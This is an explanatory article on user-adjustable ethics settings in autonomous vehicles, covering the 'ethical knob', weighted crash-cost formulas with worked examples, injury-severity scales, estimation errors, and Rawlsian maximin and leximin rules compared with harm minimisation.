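# User-adjustable ethical settings in autonomous vehicles: how they are encoded and how they shape crash choices

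## Background: crash choices and the idea of an ethics setting

An autonomous vehicle is a car whose software senses the road, plans a path and operates the steering and brakes without a human driver. Occasionally no path avoids a collision, and the software's choice of path determines who is put in danger. This may be the people in the car or third parties, meaning anyone outside the car whom the choice may harm. An ethics setting is a parameter or rule that determines how the vehicle weighs harm to some people against harm to others. It could be a number, such as the weight the software gives to a passenger's life relative to a pedestrian's, and in some proposals the user chooses that number. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have debated user-adjustable ethics settings since 2014.

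### How a car arrives at a path

Waymo, which leads the American market for driverless taxis, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a convenient guide to how a driverless car turns sensor data into driving actions.

1. Perceiving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings, and software fuses their readings into a model of the objects nearby. A stored map adds what the sensors may miss in poor visibility.
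2. Predicting. The software estimates what each of the other road users is likely to do next.
3. Planning. It generates candidate trajectories for the car, each a path with a speed along it, and selects one. In a classical planner a formula called a cost function scores every candidate, and the lowest score wins.
4. Checking. A separate layer compares the proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.
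5. Steering. Control software turns the trajectory into movements of the wheel, brakes and motor, and the cycle begins again a fraction of a second later.

Some companies combine these steps. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, complained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns raw images directly into steering commands. Such a model may still favour some people over others in a crash, but the preference would be a by-product of its training, with no separate number for anyone to adjust.

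A choice between harms arises at the planning step. The checking layer cannot settle it, since a rule against paths that risk a collision gives no guidance when every path does. Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that better engineering will not eliminate such choices, because even a car with perfect sensors and software shares the road with unpredictable people. His example is a car waiting at a red light, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that a collision follows whatever the car does next. Unlike a train, which can only speed up or slow down, a road vehicle can often compare several ways of crashing. Programmers write the logic for that decision months or years before the crash, whereas a human driver decides on the spot.

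Goodall illustrates the comparison with a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swings back and otherwise ends in a crash worse than the head-on one. To rank these options a planner needs their expected harm: the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added over the people affected. Goodall writes a simple version for a trajectory X as

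f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where x runs over the possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of an outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that trajectory.

In an invented example, leaving the bridge has a severity of 10, the head-on crash 4 and a failed attempt to squeeze past the bus 9. If the bus has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the wrong lane, squeezing past has an expected harm of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the head-on crash is the least harmful option. If that chance falls to 40 per cent, the expected harm of squeezing past drops to 3.6 and it becomes the better option. In Goodall's view, estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical task here, and setting the severities is the hardest moral one. The formula as it stands gives a harm the same weight whoever suffers it. An ethics setting changes how much each person's harm adds to the score. For example, going off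 the bridge injures only the car's occupants, so a planner that counted only harm to third parties would always choose it.

### Three standard cases

Most of the debate has used much simpler situations than the bridge. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) uses three that the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues set out in 2016. In each, the car can either hold its course or swerve, and somebody dies either way.

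| Case | If the car holds its course | If the car steers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies |
| (b) | One pedestrian dies | The car's passenger dies |
| (c) | Several pedestrians die | The car's passenger dies |

The cases descend from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot discussed in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1976. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Case (a) is nearly the same problem with a car in place of the tram. Its passenger is safe whatever happens, so a weight on passengers' lives has no effect. In the other two cases, the passenger's life is also at risk. Counting lives produces a tie in (b), so any preference for the passenger or the pedestrian decides the matter. In (c), a planner that minimises deaths sacrifices the passenger, and only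 a setting that favours passengers saves him.

A personal ethics setting is one the user can choose. With a mandatory ethics setting, the law requires the same setting in all vehicles, and users cannot change it. A manufacturer might also fix its own setting without any law requiring it. A car may also have no ethics setting, because nobody has written an explicit trade-off into it. In case (b), such a car will still hit either the pedestrian or the wall, depending on design decisions its makers made for other reasons.

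### From the tunnel problem to the ethical knob

The idea that users should have a say took shape over a few months in 2014. In June, the philosopher Jason Millar published a version of case (b), which he called the tunnel problem, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in its lane. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar thought people had focused on what the car should do and had barely discussed who has the authority to decide.

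Two months later, Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, described a selectable "ethics setting". One customer might set the car to value his own life above all others, another might have it count all lives equally and minimise harm, and a third might want to keep her legal costs down. Lin, also a philosopher, saw why manufacturers could find this attractive. If a car swerves in case (a), its maker has arranged for the passer-by's death, and if it holds its course, its maker has ignored several people it could have saved. Leaving the decision to the customer seems to spare the company this dilemma, but Lin rejected the idea, mainly because it only moves the responsibility onto the user. In September, Millar (2014) took the other side in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*. He suggested that a manufacturer that fails to obtain the user's informed consent on so grave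 a matter might be selling a kind of defective product.

Millar developed the argument behind that suggestion more fully in 2015, treating technology as a moral proxy. In medicine, a proxy is someone who makes decisions for a patient who cannot. Devices can fill a similar role. An implanted defibrillator carries out a decision to attempt resuscitation if it is switched on, and a decision to let the patient die if it is switched off. Millar argues that the tunnel problem has no answer that everyone must accept as correct, but a car that swerves or holds its course still carries out one answer on behalf of whoever set it up to behave that way. If engineers set it up, the car acts for the company, although the passenger's life is at risk. Doctors used to decide what was best for their patients in the same way, which medical ethics now condemns as paternalism. He concludes that designers should,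 within reason, build in options and leave the choice to the user. In his view, this holds even if the company happens to pick what the passenger would have picked, because the passenger still had no part in the decision.

Millar proposed asking drivers about only some crash choices, because asking about every possible crash would make cars impossible to design. He suggested a proportional test like the one used in hospitals, where staff seek explicit consent only for decisions that warrant it. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an institute for practical ethics, stresses that his "ethics package" would not allow every preference. The medical analogy is weakest where the child is concerned, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy decides mainly about his own body, while a passenger who tells the car never to swerve also decides what happens to someone else. Millar's argument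 therefore supports letting people sacrifice themselves much better than it supports letting them sacrifice others.

Contissa and his co-authors, legal scholars in Bologna, made the idea concrete in 2017 with the ethical knob, a control with three positions. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passenger to save third parties. In the impartial position, all lives count the same and the car minimises deaths, breaking ties with a default or a random draw. In the egoistic position, it sacrifices third parties to save its passenger. The user could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. For situations where it is uncertain who will die, they replace the three positions with a continuous weight. They were partly answering Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who had argued in 2016 that a mandatory setting would serve everyone better.

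### Are the cases too artificial?

Many people who work on autonomous vehicles find this discussion beside the point. They argue that real drivers hardly ever face two options with one certain death on each side, and that it would be odd to design a car around an event it will almost never meet. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) gives a technical version of this argument. Roff expects autonomous vehicles to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process. Such a car cannot determine the state of the road with certainty, because its sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the readings are slightly out of date by the time the computer has processed them. It works with probabilities instead and picks actions one after another for the reward it expects over time, so there is no single moment of choice with known results. Roff adds that a learning system would have to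 go through trolley-like crashes hundreds or thousands of times to learn a response, and that engineers would first have to specify which response was right, which philosophers disagree about.

Lin, whose defence Roff reports, treats the cases as stress tests. Even if case (a) is unlikely to happen, it can show whether a decision rule takes into account the number of people at risk, or treats killing as worse than letting die. The knob's inventors concede that certainty about outcomes is unrealistic and multiply their weights by probabilities. Roff's point about training is a reason not to teach a car ethics through simulated dilemmas, but an explicit weight in a cost function doesn't have to be learned that way. The weight applies to whatever probabilities the car has estimated, both in a crash and in ordinary driving.

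Ordinary driving distributes risk among road users, as crash choices do. A car in the middle lane of a motorway might have a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving slightly to the right probably lowers the total expected harm, because a collision with the small car would be less severe, but it also makes that collision slightly more likely. The small car's driver then bears extra risk for the benefit of others without having agreed to it. The effect hardly matters on one trip, but Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. Over that distance, a habit that shifted one collision per ten million miles from truck drivers to drivers of small cars would shift twenty. Decisions about how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a school gate also distribute risk.

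So Roff is right that the three cases poorly predict what a car will encounter, but they remain useful for checking what a rule does at its limits. Her recommendation to examine the objectives and value functions that engineers give these systems also leads back to the question of who should bear how much risk. Some recent research has moved in this direction. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is about routine driving, and the researchers featured in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) want developers to look for conflicts between values while still designing the car.

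### What cars offer in 2026

No vehicle in service in 2026 appears to offer its user an ethics setting. The closest equivalent is the choice of five speed profiles in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. According to the owner's manual, "Sloth", the default, keeps the car under the speed limit; "Chill" prefers slower lanes; "Standard" follows the flow of traffic; and "Hurry" and "Mad Max" drive progressively faster and change lanes more often. Tesla first defined all five in the manual around the turn of the year, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The profiles govern only speed and lane changes, and none determines whom the car protects in a crash. Owners who pick a faster profile do make a choice about third parties in a loose sense, since they presumably put other people at more risk by making any impact worse. The system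 is also not fully autonomous, because Tesla requires a driver who watches the road and can take over at any time.

Passengers in a Waymo have less influence over the driving than that. They can set the temperature, legroom and audio and ask the car to pull over, according to Waymo's *In-car features*, a help page for riders. The new screens that Waymo (2026) announced in July give easier access to cabin controls and media. The voice assistant that came with them can pass on a request to pull over but has no other control over the car's movement or route, the company told Just Auto. Waymo deploys its vehicles only in fleets, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes, so the company would have to offer a personal setting to each rider for each trip, rather than sell it to an owner with the car.

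Waymo's two accounts of its software mention physical limits and traffic laws, but neither mentions any weighting of passengers against other people. Explicit ethical rules for crashes are still at the research stage. *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026) proposes an added component that would learn to make ethical decisions in crashes from human feedback, with one version based on utilitarian principles and another on Kant's.

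## One number for passengers against third parties

The ethical knob is a single control that sets how much the passenger counts compared with the people outside the car. Because there is only one control, we can work out exactly what each position makes a car do and which preferences the knob cannot express.

### The three positions

With the three-position knob, the standard cases turn out as follows.

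| Case | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Steers; the passer-by dies | Steers; the passer-by dies | Steers; the passer-by dies |
| (b) One pedestrian or the passenger | Steers; the passenger dies | A tie | Holds course; the pedestrian dies |
| (c) Several pedestrians or the passenger | Steers; the passenger dies | Steers; the passenger dies | Holds course; the pedestrians die |

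The knob has no effect in case (a), where the crash threatens only third parties, so Contissa and colleagues have the car minimise deaths there. A car with a knob therefore needs a second rule that the user does not control for all such crashes.

In case (b) the impartial position uses its tie-breaker. An impartial car then behaves like an egoistic one if the manufacturer's default favours passengers, and like an altruistic one if it favours third parties. Many cars carry one person, so such ties would probably make up a fair share of these dilemmas, and someone other than the user would have settled them. In case (c) the altruistic and impartial positions agree, but they would disagree if the passengers outnumbered the people outside.

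### From positions to a weight

The table treats it as certain who will die, but in practice the car has only probabilities, as in Goodall's formula for expected harm. His *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) uses an everyday example from a Google patent. A car behind a truck could see the traffic light better by moving to the left lane, but there is a small risk that its sensors have missed a vehicle in the blind spot.

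Contissa and his co-authors turn the knob into a continuous dial to account for probabilities. The dial's position is x, the weight given to a passenger's life, which runs from 0 at the altruistic end to 1 at the egoistic end. A third party's life gets a weight of 1 − x. At x = 0.5, the two lives count equally. At x = 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much.

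Their basic formula covers one passenger and one third party. It treats death as the only harm and assumes that each option endangers only one of the two. Let p_steer be the passenger's risk of dying if the car steers, and p_hold the third party's risk of dying if the car holds its course. The planner compares two costs:

cost of steering = x · p_steer

cost of holding course = (1 − x) · p_hold

The car takes the cheaper option, so it steers when

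x · p_steer < (1 − x) · p_hold

Adding x · p_hold to both sides gives x · (p_hold + p_steer) < p_hold, and dividing by the sum of the risks gives

x < p_hold / (p_hold + p_steer)

The right-hand side is the switching point. The car steers and puts its passenger at risk if the setting is below this value, and holds course if the setting is above it. If the two are equal, the car again needs a default to break the tie.

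If both deaths are certain, the switching point is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Every setting below 0.5 has the same effect as the altruistic position, and every setting above it has the same effect as the egoistic one. The finer gradations matter only when the two risks differ. The switching point depends only on the ratio of the risks, so it is about 0.64 for risks of 90 and 50 per cent and also for risks of 0.09 and 0.05 per cent.

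### Worked examples

The examples below come from the 2017 paper, except the third, which comes from Contissa and colleagues' lecture slides on the idea.

| x | Passenger's risk if the car steers | Third party's risk if it holds course | Cost of steering | Cost of holding course | Switching point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 | Steers |
| 0.60 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | Holds course |
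| 0.60 | 10% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.91 | Steers |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.91 | Holds course |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Holds course |

The top two rows differ only in the third party's risk. When that risk falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the switching point drops below 0.6 and the car stops steering. An impartial car would still steer, because a 50 per cent chance of a death is better than a 70 per cent chance, but the mild preference for the passenger makes this car take the option more likely to kill someone.

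With x = 0.95, a 10 per cent risk to the passenger outweighs the certain death of a pedestrian. In the last row, the car kills the third party even though steering would leave both people alive 98 times out of 100. Contissa and his co-authors doubt that such settings would be legally acceptable, and a legal cap on x is one possible response. They raise no such doubt about the altruistic end, although the formula is symmetrical. At x = 0.05, a car would kill its passenger for certain to spare a pedestrian a 10 per cent risk, because the weighted risk is 0.05 for steering and 0.095 for holding course.

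A user may find it easier to think about the largest risk he would accept to prevent a stranger's certain death. Setting p_hold to 1 and solving for p_steer gives this risk as (1 − x) / x. He accepts a risk of up to 67 per cent at x = 0.6, 33 per cent at 0.75, 11 per cent at 0.9, about 5 per cent at 0.95 and about 1 per cent at 0.99. Moving the dial from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the passenger's value from 1 to 1.5 third parties, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises that value from 19 to 99. A user who nudges the dial near its upper end may therefore not realise how much has changed.

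### "Always sacrifice" is a strict priority

In the altruistic position of the three-way knob, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others. No weight between 0 and 1 reproduces this rule exactly. Suppose x = 0.01, so that a third party counts 99 times as much as the passenger. Steering would certainly kill the passenger, and holding course gives a pedestrian a 0.5 per cent risk of death. The weighted risk of death is 0.01 for steering and 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495 for holding course, so the car holds course, whereas a car in the altruistic position would steer.

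"Always" describes a strict priority, also called a lexicographic order. The planner compares the options by the risk to third parties and considers the passenger's risk only to break a tie. Setting x to exactly 0 comes close, but it ignores the passenger even when the options tie. On an empty road, holding course harms nobody and swerving into a wall kills the passenger, yet both options score 0, so the planner could choose either. A strict priority would break the tie in the passenger's favor and hold course.

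A small positive weight can reproduce the strict priority if risks come in steps. If a planner rounds every risk to a whole percentage, any positive x below about 0.0099 gives the same choices. Finer steps require a smaller weight, and if risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no positive weight reproduces the priority in every case.

Few people would want the strict version, because exact ties almost never occur when risks are finely graded, so the passenger's safety would hardly ever count. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) offers a way to soften it. A rulebook is a ranked list of rules, each with a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it, and in this version a rule counts only the part of the risk that exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, an altruistic car would treat the pedestrian's 0.5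 per cent risk as zero and hold course to save its passenger. If the pedestrian's risk were 2 per cent, the car would still kill its passenger. The threshold prevents the most absurd sacrifices, but the car's choice can still change abruptly when the risk crosses it.

Another approach limits how much harm the passenger can suffer. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) describes a "risk-averse altruist" profile, under which the car favours the person with the strongest claim to protection as long as the risk to its passenger is not severe. The car may let the passenger be hurt to protect someone else, but not killed or seriously debilitated. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough danger to other people can justify any harm to the passenger, unless those people are given zero weight.

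### What the number leaves out

The basic formula counts only deaths, but many crashes injure people without killing them. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. At an impact speed of 49 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 50 per cent, while the risk of death was slightly under 10 per cent. A planner that counts only deaths would score a crash at that speed at less than 0.1, although half the pedestrians struck would be killed or seriously injured.

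Including injuries means expressing them as fractions of a death. American transport officials already do this when they weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a moderate one as 0.047, a serious one as 0.105, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593. On that scale, injuries add at least 0.04 of a death to the expected harm of striking the pedestrian at 49 km/h, because roughly 40 per cent of pedestrians struck at that speed survive with a serious injury or worse.

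Other scales give very different results. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) simulates a car that must hit either a rigid barrier, endangering its occupants, or a group of pedestrians. It grades harm in five levels, based on impact speed for the pedestrians and the crushing of the car's front for the occupants, and gives the levels weights of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. The worst level counts 25 times as much as the one below it, whereas on the American scale a death counts only 1.7 times as much as a critical injury. The levels do not match one for one, but the steeper scale makes a car far more likely to injure several people moderately to spare one person the worst harm. As an illustration, Contissa and his co-authors put paraplegia at 0.6 of a life and losing the use of one leg at 0.3, without saying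 where the figures come from. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review that covers the knob, notes that any such number is hard to justify.

Adding injuries can also change what a user's setting means. Someone might choose x = 0.95 while thinking of his own death. With the American fractions, a serious injury that is sure to happen to him counts as 0.95 × 0.105, or about 0.10, and a stranger's certain death counts as 0.05. The car would kill the stranger to spare its passenger a serious but survivable injury. Many people who want a car to save their lives would presumably not want that, and they would need separate weights for death and injury to prevent it.

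Many manoeuvres also endanger both groups at once. If the car holds its course into a small oncoming car, the other driver might have a 90 per cent risk of dying and the passenger 30 per cent, while steering into a ditch gives the passenger a 50 per cent risk and harms nobody else. At x = 0.7, the basic formula gives 0.35 for steering and 0.27 for holding course, so the car holds course. But this leaves out the passenger's risk in the head-on crash, which adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and raises the total for holding course to 0.48. The car should therefore steer, even at this fairly selfish setting. The 2017 paper contains a more general formula that corrects the problem by adding up the harm to everyone an option affects. The switching point then depends on how much each person's risk changes between the options. Here steering lowers the other driver's risk by 0.9 and raises the passenger's by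 0.2, so the switching point is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If one option is safer for both people, the setting has no effect.

The weight 1 − x also applies equally to everyone outside the car, whether a child on the pavement, a motorcyclist or the driver of a heavy truck. The probabilities reflect some differences between them, since a truck driver is less likely than a motorcyclist to die in the same collision. But a user cannot use x to express the view that a pedestrian on a crossing has a stronger claim than one who ran into the road against a red light. The theory behind the risk-averse altruist accounts for such differences by giving each road user a "valence", a measure of the strength of that person's claim. Somebody then has to choose the criteria for the valences, which may well be more contentious than choosing x.

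A single number also gives every passenger the same weight, though the user may value them differently. Contissa and his co-authors suggest that the egoistic position could cover the user's family, and in their slides they ask students whether having children, friends or family in the car would change their choice. A mother might accept a large risk to herself to save a pedestrian, but almost none to her daughter in the back seat. With one number, she would have to accept the same risk for both. To express her preference, she would need a separate weight for each person on board.

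### When the probabilities are wrong

The examples so far take the probabilities as given, but the car has to estimate them in a fraction of a second. In the first worked example, with x = 0.6 and risks of 50 per cent for the passenger and 90 per cent for the third party, the car steers. It would hold course if the third party's risk were below 75 per cent or the passenger's were above 60. Suppose the car estimates the third party's risk at 90 per cent when the true figure is 74. It steers, with a weighted risk of 0.30, although holding course would have had a weighted risk of 0.296. The mistake is tiny by the user's own weights, but it still moves the danger from one person to another. Mistakes are always small by those weights when the true risks are close to the switching point, but a larger error in the estimate can lead to a worse choice.

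A small error in impact speed alone can greatly change the estimated risk. In Monfort and Mueller's data, a pedestrian's risk of death is 25 per cent at 59 km/h, 50 per cent at 68 and 75 per cent at 77. Suppose a user has set x = 0.6 and steering carries a 25 per cent risk to the passenger, which gives a weighted risk of 0.15. If the predicted impact speed is 68 km/h, holding course has a weighted risk of 0.20, so the car steers. If the real speed would have been 59, the weighted risk of holding course is only 0.10, so the 9 km/h error has made the car steer when it should have stayed in its lane. The curve also leaves out pedestrians aged 15 or younger, so it gives no estimate for the child in Millar's tunnel.

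Predicting whether a collision will happen at all is harder. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving system's predicted collision risks with what happened in two simulated towns. With data from the car and from roadside sensors, predicted risks of 35, 65 and 75 per cent corresponded to collisions in 24, 46 and 57 per cent of cases. The system overestimated the risk in this range, but this need not affect the knob, because errors of the same proportion cancel out. Predicted risks of 65 per cent for the third party and 35 per cent for the passenger give a switching point of 0.65, and the observed frequencies give 0.66.

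The errors will often differ, however. The passenger's risk in a crash with a wall depends mainly on the speed and structure of the car, while the pedestrian's depends on where he walks next. Suppose, for simplicity, that any collision with the pedestrian would be fatal. The car predicts a 75 per cent risk of hitting him when the true risk is 57 per cent, and correctly puts the passenger's risk from steering at 45 per cent. At x = 0.6, the weighted risk appears to be 0.30 for holding course and 0.27 for steering, so the car steers. The true figure for holding course is 0.23, so the passenger bears a risk he would have avoided under his own setting if the prediction had been accurate.

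Missed dangers are worse than exaggerated ones. When the system relied on the car's own sensors, 7.1 per cent of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit somebody, compared with 2.4 per cent when it used every available source, including other vehicles. If the predicted risk to the third party is zero, the switching point is 0 and the car holds course at any higher setting. If the true risk of a fatal collision were 7.1 per cent, and steering carried a 2 per cent risk for the passenger, the correct switching point would be 0.78. Every user with a setting between 0 and 0.78, including most altruists, would get the opposite of what they asked for.

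Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, point out that planners which limit the probability of a collision usually assume that their estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time. They study the problem with a small simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. A robot that underestimates its uncertainty breaks its safety limits, and one that overestimates it may freeze. Extreme uncertainty can also cause probability dilution, in which the robot spreads a pedestrian's possible positions so widely that the risk at any one spot looks negligible, and it drives on. In a car with a knob, dilution would lower p_hold for the people whose positions are most uncertain and make the car more likely to hold its course towards them.

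Estimates also change from moment to moment. Li and colleagues' system makes a new decision every 0.2 seconds. If the car in the first worked example revised its estimate of the third party's risk from 80 per cent to 70 and back, it would cross the 75 per cent threshold each time, and might begin to swerve, return to its lane and swerve again. That could be worse for both people than sticking to either option. A planner can prevent this by switching only when the new option is better by a clear margin, but it then follows the user's setting less exactly.

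## When a setting keeps the car on its course

At least four different rules can make a car hold its course towards a person even when it has room to turn. Below, H_hold is the expected number of deaths if the car holds its course, and H_steer is the expected number if it steers.

1. Steering does more harm. Under harm minimisation, the car steers only if H_steer < H_hold.
2. The setting favours the passenger. The planner compares the weighted risks, and with a high x the car may hold course although steering would cost fewer lives.
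3. Steering has a price of its own. The planner adds a steering penalty, k, whatever harm follows, and the car steers only if H_steer + k < H_hold.
4. A hard constraint forbids steering into a person. The planner deletes any option in which the car turns and hits a third party, then minimises harm among the options that remain.

The table compares the rules on five cases, with x at 0.75 and k at half a death. The figures in brackets are each person's risk of dying.

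| Ahead | To the side | H_hold | H_steer | Harm minimisation | Passenger weight 0.75 | Steering penalty 0.5 | Ban on steering into a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pedestrians (1.0) | One passer-by (1.0) | 5 | 1 | Steers | Steers | Steers | Holds course |
| One pedestrian (0.9) | One passer-by (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.6 | Steers | Steers | Holds course | Holds course |
| One pedestrian (0.9) | A wall, endangering one passenger (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | Steers | Holds course | Holds course | Steers |
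| One pedestrian (0.9) | Three passers-by (0.6) | 0.9 | 1.8 | Holds course | Holds course | Holds course | Holds course |
| Two third parties (0.9) | A wall, endangering four passengers (0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | Holds course | Holds course | Holds course | Holds course |

All four rules keep the car on course in the bottom two rows, so its behaviour there doesn't show which rule it follows. Across the top three rows, each rule gives a different set of results, so a tester could simulate cases like these to find out what kind of rule a car follows. The user controls only x, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 changes only the result in the third row.

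### Total harm or the worst-off person

Contissa and colleagues describe a case with one pedestrian and three passers-by. If the car stays on course, the pedestrian has a 0.9 risk of dying and the passers-by are safe. If it steers away, the pedestrian is safe but each passer-by has a 0.6 risk of dying. Steering away would therefore cause 1.8 expected deaths rather than 0.9, so a car set to minimise harm stays on course.

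The maximin rule compares the risk to the worst-affected person under each option instead of adding harms together. That risk is 0.9 for the pedestrian if the car holds course and 0.6 for any one of the passers-by if it steers. The car therefore steers, which lowers the highest risk anyone faces but doubles the expected number of deaths.

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed this rule for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He took it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked in 1971 which principles people would accept for their society if a "veil of ignorance" kept them from knowing their own position in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because any of them might end up in it.

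Leben's algorithm works with chances of survival instead of risks of death. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the procedure:

1. For each option, estimate every person's probability of survival.
2. Find the lowest of these figures for each option.
3. Choose the option whose lowest figure is the highest.
4. If options tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next-lowest ones. If a tie remains when no other figures are left, choose at random.

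The post's example has one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes but holds its course, each pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance. Because 5 per cent is the higher of the two lowest chances, the car holds its course and hits the pedestrians. On average, about 3.8 people die, compared with about one if the car had swerved. If the two percentages were swapped, the car would swerve.

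So maximin does not consistently favour holding course or steering. It steers the car into the three passers-by and keeps it on course into the four pedestrians, and in both cases the alternative has fewer expected deaths. It is also very sensitive to small differences. A gap of four percentage points between the passenger and the pedestrians decides what happens to four people, and the driving system that Li and colleagues tested had far larger errors in its estimates of collision risk.

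### What people would choose without knowing who they are

*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) rejects Leben's answer, and Contissa and colleagues use the veil of ignorance to argue against it. Someone who knows they are one of the four people in the street, but not which one, has a 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 risk of dying if the car holds its course and a 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 risk if it steers (their paper gives 0.5). A self-interested person behind the veil should therefore want the car to hold its course, which is the opposite of what maximin recommends.

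They also argue that Maximin goes wrong by treating a person with a 0.9 risk of death as worse off than a person with a 0.6 risk, when what matters to someone is whether he dies. A passer-by who is killed after facing a 0.6 risk is no better off than a pedestrian killed after facing 0.9. Over a thousand such crashes, holding course would kill about 900 people and steering about 1,800.

Contissa and his co-authors find maximin easier to accept when the injuries differ in severity and are equally likely. In their example, holding course is certain to leave the pedestrian paraplegic, while steering is certain to leave each of the three passers-by without the use of one leg. On their scale, the total harm is 0.6 of a life for holding course and 0.9 for steering, so a car set to minimise harm holds course, while one set to maximin steers. They think one might defend steering on grounds of equality,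 because the pedestrian would be left worse off than any of the passers-by would be if the car steered, though they call this very debatable.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) answers an older version of the objection. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that people behind a veil of ignorance would maximise their average prospects. Leben agrees that they would if they knew how many people were in each position, so he defends a "thick" veil that hides those numbers too. Behind it, you know that somebody faces a 0.9 risk under one option and somebody faces 0.6 under the other, but you cannot work out an average, so the cautious choice is to improve the worst position. He hides the numbers because they let people discount minorities. Someone who knows he has only a 2 per cent chance of being paraplegic can neglect the interests of paraplegics at little risk to himself.

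He also argues from the purpose of morality, which he takes to be cooperation between self-interested people. In one of his examples, two players can cooperate for a payoff of 2 each, or one can exploit the other and get 1,000 while the victim gets nothing. Maximizing the total payoff would justify the exploitation, but maximin would not, because the victim's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

This is a good argument against adding up gains when one person benefits from another's loss. It is less convincing for the street with three passers-by, where nobody benefits in that way and the four people differ only in where they happen to be standing. The thick veil also hides how many people are in each place, but this information is available to the car, and people choosing a traffic rule would obviously want to use it. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*,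 imagines road users behind a veil who do not know whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group in a crash, and suggests that they could justify a preference for saving the larger one. Leben starts from the same thought experiment but reaches a different conclusion because he removes the numbers from it.

Leben lets numbers count when options tie. If a car must hit either five pedestrians ahead or one passer-by at the side, and anyone it hits will die, the lowest chance of survival is zero under both options. An earlier version of his algorithm set aside every zero at once. That leaves only people who are certain to survive, so the options tie again and the car in effect chooses at random between five deaths and one. The version in his book, which he calls leximin, sets aside one zero from each option and compares again. Holding course still has four zeros and steering has none,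 so the car steers and saves the five.

Leximin fixes this problem only when the worst outcomes are exactly tied. If each of the five had a 1 per cent chance of surviving being hit and the passer-by had none, leximin would keep the car on course and hit all five.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* describes another rule inspired by Rawls, under which an unavoidable collision should ideally spread the expected harm equally among all the road users involved. Equality cannot be the only aim, because a path that gave everyone a 0.95 risk of death would be equal but worse for every person than one that gave the pedestrian a 0.9 risk and the others none. Maximin would at least choose the second path, because its highest individual risk is lower.

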